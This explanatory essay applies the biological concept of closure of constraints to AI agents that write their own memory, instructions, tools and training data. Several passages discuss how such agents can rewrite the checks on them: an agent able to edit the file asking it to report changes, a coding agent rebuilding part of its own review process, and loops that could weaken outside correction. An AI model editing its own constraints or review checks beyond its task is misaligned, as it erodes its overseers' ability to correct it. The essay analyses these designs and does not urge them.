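# When a self-modifying AI agent produces the constraints that govern it

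## What governs an AI agent, and what closure means

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks in several steps. The program turns some of the model's text into actions, such as opening a file or running a command, and feeds the results back to the model, which then produces the next step. Until recently, people wrote almost everything that determines how an agent behaves. Some agents now write part of it themselves: notes that guide their later work, revisions to their own instructions, and in a few cases new versions of the code that runs them. Theoretical biologists have long studied a related arrangement, which they call closure, in which organisms make the parts that keep them running.

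### The parts of an agent

The core of an AI agent is the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. A developer sets them first by pretraining on a huge body of text and then by post-training, which shapes how the model responds by default and what it tends to refuse. In ordinary use the weights don't change and the model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so any other information it uses has to be supplied as input.

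The scaffold, which many engineers call the harness, assembles that input. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines it as the loop, tools, context management and guardrails around a model, and United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) includes maintaining state and resuming work among its tasks. The system prompt is the standing text that the scaffold places before a conversation. Tools are the operations it lets the model call, such as web search or a command line, and memory is text that it stores in one session and supplies in another. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*, an overly permissive tool can leave even a well-trained model open to exploitation.

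| Part | Who normally writes it | How long it lasts | How an agent can come to write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, through training | Until the developer releases a new model | Its output becomes training data for the next model |
| Later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) | The developer or a customer | Until someone restores an earlier copy of the weights | It generates the examples or starts the training run |
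| System prompt | The developer, or the company that deploys the agent | Until someone replaces it | The scaffold installs the model's rewrite as the next prompt |
| Instruction files | The user or the user's team | Until someone edits them | On request, or with standing permission |
| Memory | Often the agent | Across sessions, until the user or the agent deletes it | Writing it is part of the agent's ordinary work |
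| Tools | The developer | Until the next software update | It writes a small program and saves it for reuse |
| Scaffold | The developer | Until the next software update | It changes its own source code |

One example is a coding assistant working on a company's software project. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, is a convenient model because it keeps two stores of text with different authors. The user writes standing instructions in a file named CLAUDE.md, such as "run the tests before committing a change." The assistant writes notes for itself in a folder called auto memory. Anthropic lists four kinds of notes: the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, the state of the project, and where to find outside information.

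Suppose the user tells the assistant to install packages with the program pnpm, never with npm, and the assistant saves a note. When the next session opens, the scaffold loads the index of the notes (its first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first), so the assistant can use pnpm without being told again. The scaffold deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes until the user or the assistant removes them. The user can also say "add this to CLAUDE.md", and the assistant will write the line into the instruction file. A setup command has the assistant draft the whole file from what it finds in the code. So a file that nominally holds the user's instructions may be written largely by the assistant.

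The scaffold delivers CLAUDE.md to the model as a message after the system prompt, and Anthropic warns users that nothing guarantees strict compliance. If two instructions conflict, the model may follow either. To block an action regardless of what the model outputs, a user has to write either a hook, which is a command the scaffold runs at a fixed point, or a permission setting, which the scaffold enforces. Operative constraints are rules that affect what the agent does, as opposed to rules that exist only on paper. A line in an instruction file may be either, and the only way to tell is to observe the agent's behaviour.

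The same caution applies to the specification, which is what the designers have laid down about how the agent should behave. The coding assistant's specification is partly in the weights, as a result of post-training, partly in the system prompt and partly in code. An agent that can edit one of these may leave the others unchanged.

### Agents that write their own parts

An agent modifies itself, as the term is used here, when its activity changes something that will shape its later activity. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, reserves the term "self-evolving" for systems that do this repeatedly, in a loop that runs by itself, though human designers may still set outer limits. Its examples belong in different rows of the table above. Self-Rewarding LM trains on data it generated. Reflexion stores lessons from its earlier attempts as text, and Voyager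 writes new tools. Gödel Agent redesigns its own workings, including the procedure by which it makes changes.

Some products invite the practice. OpenClaw, an agent with access to a user's messages, files and calendar, comes with a template for a self-description file, SOUL.md. The template includes the words "this file is yours to evolve" and a request that the agent inform the user of any change. That request is a weak safeguard because the agent may rewrite the file that contains it. Researchers have also let models rewrite their own system prompts. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) covers 54 runs in which models did this over successive rounds.

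*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev et al., 2026) describes a coding agent of the same name that goes further than any of these. Its prompts, tools and core code all sit in a repository that it edits, and each edit passes through a review before becoming part of the program that runs the next task. One long-running copy, Hope, had been working in public for 161 days by 6 August 2026. People may point out faults or propose features, but the agent decides what to change. When users noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice, it traced the error and added a check. When its reviews of its own code kept failing because they exceeded the model's input limit, it rebuilt the procedure that selects which code a review includes, thereby changing part of the process that reviews its own edits. A supervisor program remains outside the agent's ordinary control and intercepts the operator's stop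 command before the agent handles it. The agent's normal tools also cannot raise the spending limit.

The part an agent rewrites affects how easily anyone can notice and undo the change. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) ranks the parts by visibility. A reviewer can read a self-description file, compare versions and restore an old one. A reviewer can also read stored memories, but can't tell from them how strongly they will influence later decisions. A change in weights is visible only in the agent's behaviour. Unlike the other changes, it alters whatever interprets the instructions while leaving the instructions the same.

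Tallam also argues that a self-description works like a constitution when the scaffold loads it into every session. An agent that writes "be bolder" into such a file may act differently at once, whereas a person who resolves to be bolder usually stays much the same for a while. The argument holds to the extent that the model follows the file, and Anthropic's warning about compliance means this can't be assumed in any given case.

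### Closure

A constraint is something that channels a process while staying unchanged by it for as long as the process takes. When a ball rolls down an inclined plane, for example, the plane narrows the paths open to the ball and does not change during the few seconds of the roll. *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (Montévil and Mossio, 2015) uses this example to show a constraint that does not depend on the process it channels. Somebody else put the plane there, and the rolling does nothing to make or maintain it.

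An enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, constrains that reaction much as the plane constrains the ball. It holds molecules in position so that they react more readily, and it remains intact afterward. But enzymes decay, so the cell has to keep making new ones. It does this through reactions guided by other enzymes and structures, which it also makes. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) contrasts the cell with a car, which also depends on constraints to turn the release of energy into motion but builds none of them.

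The same pattern appears on a larger scale in Bich (2024), in *Biological Organization*, which follows sugar through a mammal. The gut, the blood vessels and the enzymes in the liver channel its uptake, transport and storage, and the sugar supplies energy for the processes that rebuild gut, vessels and enzymes. Closure of constraints is the general name for this situation: a set of constraints in which each one directly depends on another member for its production or upkeep and helps to produce another in turn. (The exact conditions need some notation and a careful treatment of time.)

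*Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems* (Mossio, Bich and Moreno, 2013) traces the idea of closure to Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790), which describes an organism as a thing whose parts produce one another. The idea's modern form owes much to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. In 1967 he addressed an apparent contradiction between biologists' view of organisms as open systems, through which matter and energy flow, and the fact that an organism holds together as a unit. His answer, which *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) quotes, was that an organism is open in its exchanges with its surroundings but closed in the circular organisation of its parts.

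In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this circular organisation autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components. Montévil and Mossio object that this account never specifies which constituents are closed or how, so almost any circular chain of events might seem to qualify. Robert Rosen, an American theoretical biologist, proposed a sharper criterion. He distinguished between the material a thing arises from and its "efficient cause", which is whatever acts on that material to produce the thing. He held that a system is alive if and only if it produces all its efficient causes itself. This criterion excludes ordinary cycles, but it gives biologists little help in deciding what counts as an efficient cause in an actual cell.

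Stuart Kauffman started from physics. A release of energy does useful work only if something constrains it, as a cylinder constrains expanding gas, and building a constraint takes work. An engineer provides an engine's constraints, whereas a cell uses some of its work to rebuild its own. Mossio (2013), in *Closure, causal*, quotes Kauffman's summary of this cycle: "work begets constraints beget work". Montévil and Mossio (2015) combined Rosen's and Kauffman's ideas by replacing Rosen's efficient causes with constraints and using Kauffman's cycle to tie them to the flow of energy. Mossio, Bich and Moreno had used the phrase "closure of constraints" two years earlier, but the 2015 paper gave it a formal definition.

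Researchers still do not fully agree. Bich, for example, holds that mutual production does not fully describe an organism, because a cell must also switch its enzymes on and off as circumstances require.

### Feedback and isolation

Closure differs from feedback, though Rubin and colleagues regard confusion between the two as widespread. A thermostat, for example, works by feedback. It measures a room's temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the heater on or off, which changes the temperature it measures next. This loop keeps the temperature steady, but it lacks closure because nothing in it makes the thermostat, the heater or the setting.

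Cells contain loops of this kind as well. In a common one that Bich describes, the end product of a chain of reactions attaches to the first enzyme in the chain and shuts it down, so that the product does not pile up. This loop regulates how much the enzyme does, whereas closure concerns where the enzyme came from. Not every self-sustaining pattern is closed in this sense either. A hurricane keeps itself going for days, but outside conditions largely determine the processes that sustain it.

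The coding assistant uses feedback when it changes code, runs the tests, reads the failures and tries again, but the instruction to run tests stays as the user wrote it. If the failures lead the assistant to rewrite that instruction, its activity has changed one of its own constraints, which a thermostat cannot do. Rewriting one instruction is not enough for closure. The new instruction would also have to help produce another constraint, and the chain of dependence would have to lead back to that instruction.

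A system that is closed in the biologists' sense can also be open to its surroundings. Organisms eat, breathe and perceive, and Mossio lists matter, energy and information among the things they exchange with their environment. An agent's reliance on electricity and on its users' requests therefore does not by itself rule out closure. Tallam uses the term "autopoietic closure" when an agent's outputs become part of the data that reshapes it, and fears that this loop could grow more coherent while outside correction becomes less effective. That may well happen to an agent that selects its own training data, but it does not follow from closure alone, since a system can produce its own constraints and still respond to correction.

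The line in the instruction file that requires tests before every commit could have got there in three ways. The user may have typed it, the user may have dictated it to the assistant, or the assistant may have added it unprompted, guided by one of its earlier notes. In the third case, the line may now influence which notes the assistant writes next. In the following session, the line looks the same in all three cases and can have the same effect. The difference appears when someone deletes it. In the first two cases the rule is probably gone, but in the third the note that led to it remains, and the assistant may write the rule again. When does an agent produce the rules it follows, and what does that change for the people who built it?

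## The formal definition of closure of constraints

Montévil and Mossio define in turn what a constraint is, when one constraint depends on another, when that dependence is direct, and when a set of constraints is closed. The definition has to exclude ordinary cycles such as the water cycle.

### Constraints

Take any process in which A becomes B. Something else, C, is a constraint on that process at a time scale τ (the Greek letter tau) if it meets two conditions:

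1. C makes a difference. Under its influence the process has a different result, at that time scale, than it would have without it.
2. The features of C that make this difference stay the same through the process, at that same time scale.

Blood vessels meet both conditions. Without them, oxygen would only diffuse through the body, whereas the vessels carry it close to every cell. They do this through their shape, which stays the same while the blood travels from the lungs to the cells. Over longer periods the body grows new vessels, so on that scale the vessels themselves change. An enzyme also meets both conditions. It binds to other molecules during the reaction but is back in its original state when the reaction ends.

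Something is a constraint only in relation to a particular process and time scale. Mossio, Montévil and Longo (2016), in *Theoretical principles for biology*, give the example of crystallins, proteins that keep the lens of the eye transparent but act as enzymes in other organs. The time scale is also different from the total duration of the process. A bacterium may digest lactose for as long as the supply lasts, but the relevant time scale for its enzyme is the time the enzyme needs to digest a given quantity.

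The second condition separates constraints from ingredients. A process uses up its ingredients, while no matter or energy passes from a constraint into the process. Montévil and Mossio argue that the heart meets this condition even though it gives the blood energy, because that energy comes from chemical fuel in the muscle cells, which the heartbeat consumes. The constraint is the arrangement of fibres, chambers and electrical pathways that directs this energy into the blood, and each beat leaves it almost unchanged. A cloud in the water cycle fails the condition because it turns into rain, which makes it an ingredient of the next stage.

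### Dependence

Constraints wear out over longer periods, at least in organisms, and something has to repair or replace them. A constraint C1 depends on another constraint C2 when C2 constrains a process that produces or maintains the features C1 needs to act as a constraint. An enzyme, for instance, depends on the cell's ribosomes, which assemble proteins, and on messenger RNA, which carries the sequence they follow. Both shape the new enzyme, and neither is used up in making it. The amino acids become part of the enzyme, so it does not depend on them in this technical sense.

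One constraint depends on another only if the other helps make or maintain it. Suppose C2 constrains the production of a raw material, and C1 constrains a later process that uses the material. The later process depends on the earlier one, but C1 does not depend on C2, because C2 does not help make or maintain C1.

Dependence can also be mutual. The gut lining supplies the blood vessels with nutrients, and the vessels carry nutrients and oxygen back to the lining, whose cells live only a few days.

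When several constraints act one after another to produce something, it depends directly on the last of them. C1 depends directly on C2 if, for at least one relevant feature of C1, no process that contributes to that feature comes after the one C2 constrains. For example, a new enzyme still has to fold into its working shape after the ribosome has assembled it. In animal and plant cells, other proteins guide this folding in a compartment called the endoplasmic reticulum. The enzyme's shape therefore depends directly on those proteins and only indirectly on the messenger RNA, but the number of enzymes depends directly on the messenger RNA. The same two constraints can thus be directly related in one respect and indirectly related in another.

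Montévil and Mossio use direct dependence to exclude looser partnerships. They imagine a group of people in which some hunt and others cook. Everyone benefits from everyone else, but other processes come between the hunt and the upkeep of the hunters' and cooks' bodies, so the dependence on hunting is presumably indirect. They admit they offer no theoretical justification for making direct dependence so important, but they assume that a system as tightly coordinated as an organism needs close control over the upkeep of each part.

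### The closed set

Montévil and Mossio say that a set of constraints has overall closure if each member depends directly on another member and helps, directly or indirectly, to produce another. The set has strict closure if it also cannot be split into two closed sets. This requirement prevents two independent systems from counting as one.

They illustrate the definition with a diagram of five constraints. As Bich describes its central loop, C2 is needed to produce C4, C4 to produce C3, and C3 to produce C2.

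| Constraint | Does another constraint help to produce it? | Does it help to produce another constraint? | Is it in the closed set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Yes | No | No |
| C2 | Yes, C3 does | Yes, C4 | Yes |
| C3 | Yes, C4 does | Yes, C2 | Yes |
| C4 | Yes, C2 does | Yes, C3 | Yes |
| C5 | No | Yes | No |

C1 is a by-product of the system and does not produce any constraint itself. C5 helps produce a constraint, but nothing in the diagram produces C5.

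A constraint with a "yes" in both middle columns does not always belong to a closed set. In a factory, one machine may make a second machine that makes a third. The second is both produced and productive, but it belongs to no closed set because nothing leads from the third machine back to the first. The definition excludes this case by requiring each member of the set to be produced by another member and to produce another member.

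### Slow and fast dependence

Each member of a closed set has two time scales, one at which it acts and one at which another constraint produces it. Dependence is slow when the production scale is the longer one. This is true of most enzymes, since a cell takes longer to make an enzyme than the enzyme takes to catalyse a reaction. The enzyme seems stable during the reaction because it changes slowly by comparison.

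Dependence is fast when a constraint is produced on a shorter timescale than the one on which it acts. For example, protein synthesis produces the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, which constrains the much slower hardening of bone. The body has to keep making the enzyme so that the overall supply stays steady while bone forms.

Montévil and Mossio state that a closed set must contain both kinds of dependence, and the diagram shows why. Suppose C2 acts over minutes, C4 over hours and C3 over days. C2 produces C4, so C4 takes minutes to make and acts for hours. C4 produces C3, so C3 takes hours to make and acts for days. Both are cases of fast dependence. But C3 produces C2, so C2 takes days to make and acts for minutes, which is the other kind. The loop has to return to the time scale where it began, so it cannot get slower at every step.

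The same argument works for any values. Write τ2, τ3 and τ4 for the scales at which the three constraints act, and subtract from each the scale at which its producer acts:

(τ4 − τ2) + (τ3 − τ4) + (τ2 − τ3) = 0

None of the three differences can be zero, because a constraint cannot stay fixed on the timescale on which another constraint produces it. So if they add up to zero, at least one must be positive (fast dependence) and at least one negative (slow dependence).

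### What stays outside

A closed set never includes everything that acts on it. Montévil and Mossio hold that closure always exists relative to outside conditions, including several external constraints. For example, gravity influences how an embryo develops, but the embryo does not produce it.

A constraint outside the closed set may affect the set and be affected by it. It counts as a member only if it depends directly on another member for the features that make it a constraint and also helps produce a member. This requirement is weaker than Rosen's, which covered every efficient cause in the system. Montévil and Mossio look for a subset of constraints that produce one another, treat it as the system, and assign all other constraints to its environment.

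### Closure as a graph

A definition built from relations of dependence can be drawn as dots joined by arrows, which mathematicians call a directed graph. Brown and Vittadello (2025), in *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs*, use dots for processes. An arrow from p to q means that p directly enables q, and a researcher who draws one has to establish two facts:

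- Without p, q would not be happening in this system.
- For some period, p and q overlap in space and physically interact.

Protein synthesis in a cell would stop if ribosomes did not spread through it, so the arrow between them is correct. Chemists can join amino acids in a laboratory without ribosomes, so the same arrow would be wrong there. A tree that releases a seed enables a seedling to grow after the next rain, but only indirectly, because the tree is no longer releasing the seed by then.

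These arrows differ somewhat from Montévil and Mossio's dependences. "Direct" here means that two processes are in contact, whereas for Montévil and Mossio it refers to the last step in a chain of production. Using processes as dots also means that more systems qualify: Brown and Vittadello accept that candles, tornadoes and the water cycle have a closure of processes, though not necessarily of constraints. But their proofs rely only on the pattern of arrows, so the results also hold for a graph whose dots are constraints and whose arrows are direct dependences.

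In their terms, a graph is closed if every dot has at least one arrow coming in and at least one going out. Every closed graph contains a cycle. To see why, take a longest path that follows the arrows without visiting a dot twice, and call its first dot v. Since the graph is closed, an arrow leads to v from some dot u. That dot must already be on the path, because otherwise adding it at the front would make a longer path. Going from v along the path to u and then back to v therefore completes a cycle.

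The proof assumes a finite number of dots and uses only the incoming arrows. If every constraint in a finite set has a producer within the set, the set must contain a loop. The requirement for outgoing arrows excludes by-products such as C1.

Brown and Vittadello call a graph strictly closed if it is closed and no smaller graph inside it is closed. They prove that the strictly closed graphs are exactly the cycles. A strictly closed graph contains a cycle, and a cycle is closed, so the cycle must be the whole graph. Conversely, removing any dot or arrow from a cycle leaves at least one dot with no arrow coming in.

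This is not what Montévil and Mossio mean by strict closure. Take three constraints, where A and B produce each other and B and C produce each other:

A ⇄ B ⇄ C

The three constraints are not strictly closed by Brown and Vittadello's test, because A and B already form a closed pair. They are strictly closed by Montévil and Mossio's test, because splitting them into two groups always separates B from A or C, and neither A nor C can be part of a closed set without B. Organisms resemble this graph more than a single cycle, since many of their constraints depend on the same few things, such as the cell membrane, ribosomes or blood vessels. Brown and Vittadello's test is useful for finding the smallest loops in a system, and Montévil and Mossio's for deciding whether something is one system or two.

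Even for that purpose, their wording is a little too strong. They treat two cells as a single closed system when each could be closed alone but the two have come to depend directly on each other. Taken literally, the third requirement forbids this, since the pair splits into two closed sets, one for each cell. The requirement makes better sense if it allows a set to split this way when each half depends directly on the other.

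Treating the pair as one system creates a further problem, because organisms depend on one another so often that few of them would count as closed individually. Montévil and Mossio therefore add a graded measure, the tendency to closure. As a region of space expands from inside one cell, the number of dependences it contains rises quickly while it takes in the rest of the cell, levels off at the cell's edge, and rises again when the region reaches the second cell. The flat stretch marks a boundary between the two organisms, even though they sustain each other.

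### How finely to draw the parts

Whether a graph contains a cycle can depend on what its author counts as one part. Brown and Vittadello show this with a small chemical network in which Reaction 1 enables Reaction 2, and Reaction 2 enables Reaction 3:

1 → 2 → 3

There is no cycle here. But someone might regard Reactions 1 and 3 as two stages of one larger process and draw them as a single dot:

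(1 + 3) ⇄ 2

Now there is a cycle, although the chemistry has not changed. Merging can also hide a cycle. If two processes enable each other, drawing them as one dot removes the arrows between them. Brown and Vittadello therefore draw an arrow from the merged dot to itself to show that it contains a cycle.

How long molecules last also matters. Reaction 3 needs a molecule that Reaction 2 makes. If the molecule breaks down quickly, Reaction 3 stops when Reaction 2 does, and the arrow between them is correct. If the system has built up a large stock of the molecule, Reaction 3 continues after Reaction 2 stops, and the arrow may no longer be justified.

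Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Bich reports that Cusimano and Sterner doubt that constraints, and therefore closure, can be identified in only one way, and think the identification depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Brown and Vittadello agree that closure depends partly on perspective but count this as an advantage, because comparing two drawings shows where two analyses of a system differ. Montévil and Mossio, by contrast, argue that the level of detail does not usually affect whether something is a constraint. For example, a blood vessel channels blood whether one describes it as a smooth tube or as many cells arranged in a tube.

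Their definition does exclude some drawings that are too detailed. A single cell in a vessel wall has a negligible effect on blood flow, so it fails the first condition and does not get its own dot. But the definition does not forbid merging Reactions 1 and 3.

The counterfactual test gives a reason to prefer the finer drawing here. If Reaction 2 stops, Reaction 3 stops too, but Reaction 1 continues. The arrow from Reaction 2 to the merged dot is therefore correct only for Reaction 3, and anyone who relied on it would wrongly predict that the whole network shuts down. A cycle that disappears when the parts are drawn separately is weak evidence of closure. One could likewise draw an AI agent's instruction file as a single part or line by line.

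### Whether the definition admits too much

The best-known objection to these theories is that they apply to too many things. In *Against Organizational Functions*, Garson (2017) makes this objection to using closure to explain biological function. On that view, roughly, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helps maintain the body, and so the heart itself.

Garson begins with an example from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, in which a laboratory hose leaks a gas that knocks out any scientist who tries to seal it. The leak persists because it has this effect, but nobody would say that its function is to knock out scientists. Montévil and Mossio's definition can exclude this case because it requires at least two constraints that help to produce or maintain each other, and the unconscious scientists do nothing to maintain the leak.

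Panic disorder is a harder case. After one panic attack, a person becomes more alert to unusual bodily sensations and more likely to mistake one for a heart attack, which brings on another panic attack. The person also avoids whatever seemed to cause the first attack, and so never learns that it was harmless. The alertness, false belief and attacks play different roles and sustain one another. Garson argues that an organisational theory would have to give them functions, although doctors regard the condition as a malfunction.

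Montévil and Mossio have a rule that might help. They attribute closure only to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints that a description contains. The heart and lungs depend on each other, for example, but only the full set of organs is closed. By this rule, a loop inside a person would not count as closed if it belonged to the larger closed system of the body. Panic disorder probably does not belong to that system, because it does not help sustain the body that sustains it. Garson also considers a simpler reply, granting functions only to parts that help the whole organism, but he rejects it because the theory's supporters also want to apply the theory to ecosystems.

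A better defence is to treat closure as a framework for building models and give up the idea that it defines life or function. Montévil and Mossio's stated aims support this reading. They present closure as a general feature that others might use to develop models of organisms, and they say that a closed system need not be an organism. Biologists have used the framework this way to study breast cells grown in a gel, adding or removing constraints to find out what each one contributes.

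On this reading, an odd example does not refute the definition. If the parts of panic disorder do sustain one another, calling them closed is useful because it predicts that treating the alertness alone may fail, since the remaining false belief can bring it back. Garson himself allows that the theory may work as an account of something other than function, such as autonomy. But this defence makes "closed" a less informative term. It means only that certain constraints maintain one another, whether or not the system is alive, its parts have functions or its persistence is good for anyone.

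## Applying the definition to prompts, memory, tools and weights

Montévil and Mossio wrote their definition with organisms in mind. Applying it to each part of an AI agent is an interpretation, not a published result, and someone who divided the agent differently could reach other conclusions. For each part, as for an enzyme in a cell, we ask whether it makes a difference to what happens, whether it stays the same while it acts, and what produced it.

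The answers depend on the time scale chosen. For the coding assistant, a natural choice is a session, in which the assistant may take dozens of steps to finish one task.

### What stays fixed during a session

At each step of a session, the model reads the transcript and produces a command, and the scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the transcript. On the scale of a session, the transcript is therefore part of the process, as is a to-do list that the assistant rewrites as it works. The system prompt, the instructions in CLAUDE.md and the index of notes loaded at the start normally stay the same throughout the session, so they meet the second condition, as do the weights and the code of the tools.

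On the scale of a single step the transcript would pass too, because it doesn't change while the model reads it.

The second condition, that the text stay unchanged, excludes less in software than in a cell. A chemical reaction uses up its ingredients, but a program can read a file any number of times without changing it. Even the user's request stays unchanged through the session, so it literally meets the definition of a constraint, though an external one. In an agent, the condition mostly excludes text that the agent rewrites as it works. Whether a text counts as a constraint therefore depends more on the first condition, that it make a difference.

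### Whether a stored note makes a difference

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. They ran four kinds of agent that store experience as text, without changing the weights, using 13 models in 9 environments. Some of the stored text was full records of earlier successful attempts, and the rest was condensed into lessons and rules of thumb. Before the agent read the text, the researchers emptied it, shuffled its steps, swapped in material from unrelated tasks or overwrote it with meaningless symbols. Tampering with the full records lowered success on most tasks, but tampering with the condensed lessons usually changed little. Larger models were no more sensitive to changes in the condensed lessons than small ones.

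One of the four, ReasoningBank, stores only condensed lessons. Removing them lowered its success on all four groups of web tasks tested, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols had almost no effect. The block of text therefore helped, but apparently not because of the lessons' content.

This matters for closure because one constraint depends on another only for the features through which the other acts. If a note helps only because there is some text under a certain heading, the scaffold supplies the feature that helps, the lesson in the note has no effect, and the agent has not produced a constraint by writing it.

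The finding doesn't show that self-written notes have no effect in general, because Zhao and colleagues mainly report success rates, and a note can change how an agent works without changing how often it succeeds. "Use pnpm, never npm" is one such note, since the packages may get installed either way. It is also more specific than many of the condensed lessons, which the researchers say agents neglect partly because they are vague.

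A constraint also doesn't have to be useful. *SkillsBench* (2026) had agents write skills, which are packaged instructions for a type of task, and then attempt the tasks using only those skills. In the three set-ups tested, the agents' success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with no skills. Curated skills raised success rates by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Skills that make an agent perform worse still affect what it does, so they meet the first condition too.

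### What produces each part

When the user corrects the assistant, the model generates a note and a command to save it, and a tool writes the file. The weights, the system prompt, CLAUDE.md, the notes already loaded and the tool's code can all affect this process, and none of them changes during it. The new note depends on whichever of them made a difference.

Suppose an assistant's prompt includes a CLAUDE.md file with the rule "after a failed build, note what the tests missed." The notes it saves to memory then depend on that rule. After a few weeks, the notes show that nearly every failure involved the payment code, so the assistant changes the rule to "after a failed build, note which payment test was missing." The new rule depends on the earlier notes and will shape later ones.

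The rule and the notes also act on different time scales, as constraints in a closed set should. The notes loaded at the start of a session act only until it ends, and the assistant needs one session to revise the rule. The revised rule then stands for weeks and shapes the notes written during that time. So the rule depends on the notes over the short time scale, and the notes depend on the rule over the long one.

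Some agents change several components at once. *ESI* (2026) describes one in which a language model directs a second model that controls physical actions. The system keeps its prompt, skill catalogue and weights fixed during each round, then revises the prompt, the skills and the second model's weights for the next. Only the language model's own weights stay the same throughout.

Every part of this loop acts for the same length of time, and every dependence in it can be fast. The rule that a closed set needs both slow and fast dependence does not apply here, because it was derived for constraints that each act on one time scale. A saved prompt acts on two, since it steers a whole round of tasks and then the brief revision that produces its successor. The old version stays intact while the system writes the new one, so both conditions for a constraint still hold.

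Treating successive versions as one constraint has a precedent in biology. Montévil and Mossio point out that a cell replaces individual enzymes but maintains the population of them. An agent likewise maintains its prompt while replacing individual versions of it.

### Five designs

In the table, W stands for the weights, P for the prompt (including instruction files), M for memory, T for tools the agent has written and D for training data it has written. An arrow from one letter to another means the second part depends directly on the first. The table leaves out the scaffold, which is an external constraint in all five designs.

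| Design | Arrows | Closed set | Outside the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Frozen chatbot | None | None | W, P |
| (b) Agent that writes only its memory | W → M, P → M, M → M | None, unless memory divides into parts that produce each other | W, P |
| (c) Agent whose memory and prompt shape each other's revision | W → M, W → P, M ⇄ P | M and P | W |
| (d) The same, with self-written tools | As in (c), plus W → T, M ⇄ T | M, P and any tool that helps to produce another member | W, other tools |
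| (e) The same, with self-written training data | As in (d), plus W → D and possibly D → W | As in (d), plus W and D if the data count as a constraint | The training program; W as well, if the data do not count |

In design (a) (the chatbot), people or earlier training produced everything that stays fixed. The chatbot's replies influence its later ones, but only as part of a transcript that grows with every turn and disappears when the conversation ends.

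In design (b), memory alone doesn't form a closed set. Old notes influence new ones, so memory has an arrow to itself, but each member of a closed set has to depend on at least one *other* member. Brown and Vittadello also don't let anything enable itself, and they take such an arrow to stand only for a cycle among smaller parts.

Whether memory contains such a cycle depends on how the agent uses it. The assistant might keep a note about what is worth recording, follow it when adding other notes to a folder, and revise it in light of those notes. The guiding note and the notes in the folder then produce each other. This is design (c) with the prompt stored in the memory folder.

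If the agent only ever adds notes and never revises or replaces one, the notes cannot form a cycle, because each can depend only on notes that already existed. Grouping the notes by kind could still produce a cycle, with corrections influencing project notes and project notes influencing later corrections. But that cycle, like the one among the merged chemical reactions, would come only from the grouping.

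**Memory and prompt.** Design (c) is the smallest in the table that is clearly closed. The weights correspond to C5 in Montévil and Mossio's diagram, since they help produce both the notes and the rule but are produced by neither. The design is closed even though the weights, which are outside the closure, have an overwhelming influence on it. Another model given the same notes and rule might make quite different revisions.

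**Tools.** A self-written tool belongs to the closed set in design (d) only if it helps to produce another member. A script that searches test logs and drafts notes from them qualifies if the notes led the assistant to write the script. A script that converts dates for the user does not qualify, however often the assistant runs it, because it is a by-product like C1 in the diagram.

### When a training program acts last

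In design (e), the memory, the prompt and some tools already form a closed set. The remaining question is whether the weights also belong to it.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, describe SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training data. In one of its two tasks, the model has to absorb the information in a passage of text:

1. The model writes several sets of statements that follow from the passage.
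2. For each set, a training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the statements.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The set whose copy improved the most earns a reward.
5. The training program fine-tunes the original model on the rewarded sets, so that it will write more like them.

Direct dependence concerns only the last process in the chain, and the training program, which people wrote and own, constrains that process. If the statements are raw material, as amino acids are for an enzyme, the training program is the only constraint on it. The new weights then depend directly on the training program and only indirectly on the old weights. On this strict reading, the weights stay outside the closed set, which is the same in design (e) as in design (d).

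But a training program doesn't change the examples it reads, so they can be used again. That makes them more like messenger RNA, which counts as a constraint, than like amino acids. If the data are also a constraint, they act on the training run at the same time as the program, and the new weights depend directly on both. The data depend directly on the old weights, which gives a cycle, W ⇄ D. The training program then becomes an external constraint.

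This looser reading fits the definition better, because the examples meet both conditions for a constraint, but its breadth is a problem. Zweiger and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is data generated by programs. A company whose staff pick out some of a model's answers and use them to train its successor would have the same cycle, even if they chose every example and started every run. Anyone who shares Montévil and Mossio's concern with close control has a reason to keep the strict reading.

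Dependence always concerns particular features, so looking at particular features of the weights removes some of the disagreement. In SEAL, the model writes the wording of the training examples. Which examples survive depends on the questions, which the model did not write, and how far each example moves the weights depends on the training program. The new weights therefore depend on the model, the questions and the training program, so there is no single answer to who produced them.

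How much the model decides can also vary. In SEAL's other task, on visual puzzles, the model chooses the number of passes over the data and the size of each adjustment from a menu of settings. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) extends the passage task by having the model choose the main settings and write the template, which people wrote in the original. The template tells the model what kind of examples to produce, such as implications or paraphrases. The researchers fixed only the basic method of training the model to predict the next piece of text.

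In *RSI-Opt* (2026), a coding agent can change part of what the earlier systems kept fixed. It watches a training run and, at scheduled pauses, rewrites the rule that turns measured errors into changes in the weights. The data order, the measure of error and the rest of the training script stay fixed. The run trains another model, so the agent's edits do not affect the agent itself. *DARWIN* (2026) prompts models to rewrite one another's training code and then selects among the results, so a model's edits do affect it indirectly. If two models write each other's code, the pair produces its own last constraint, although neither model does so alone. The pair, or the whole population, might then be closed.

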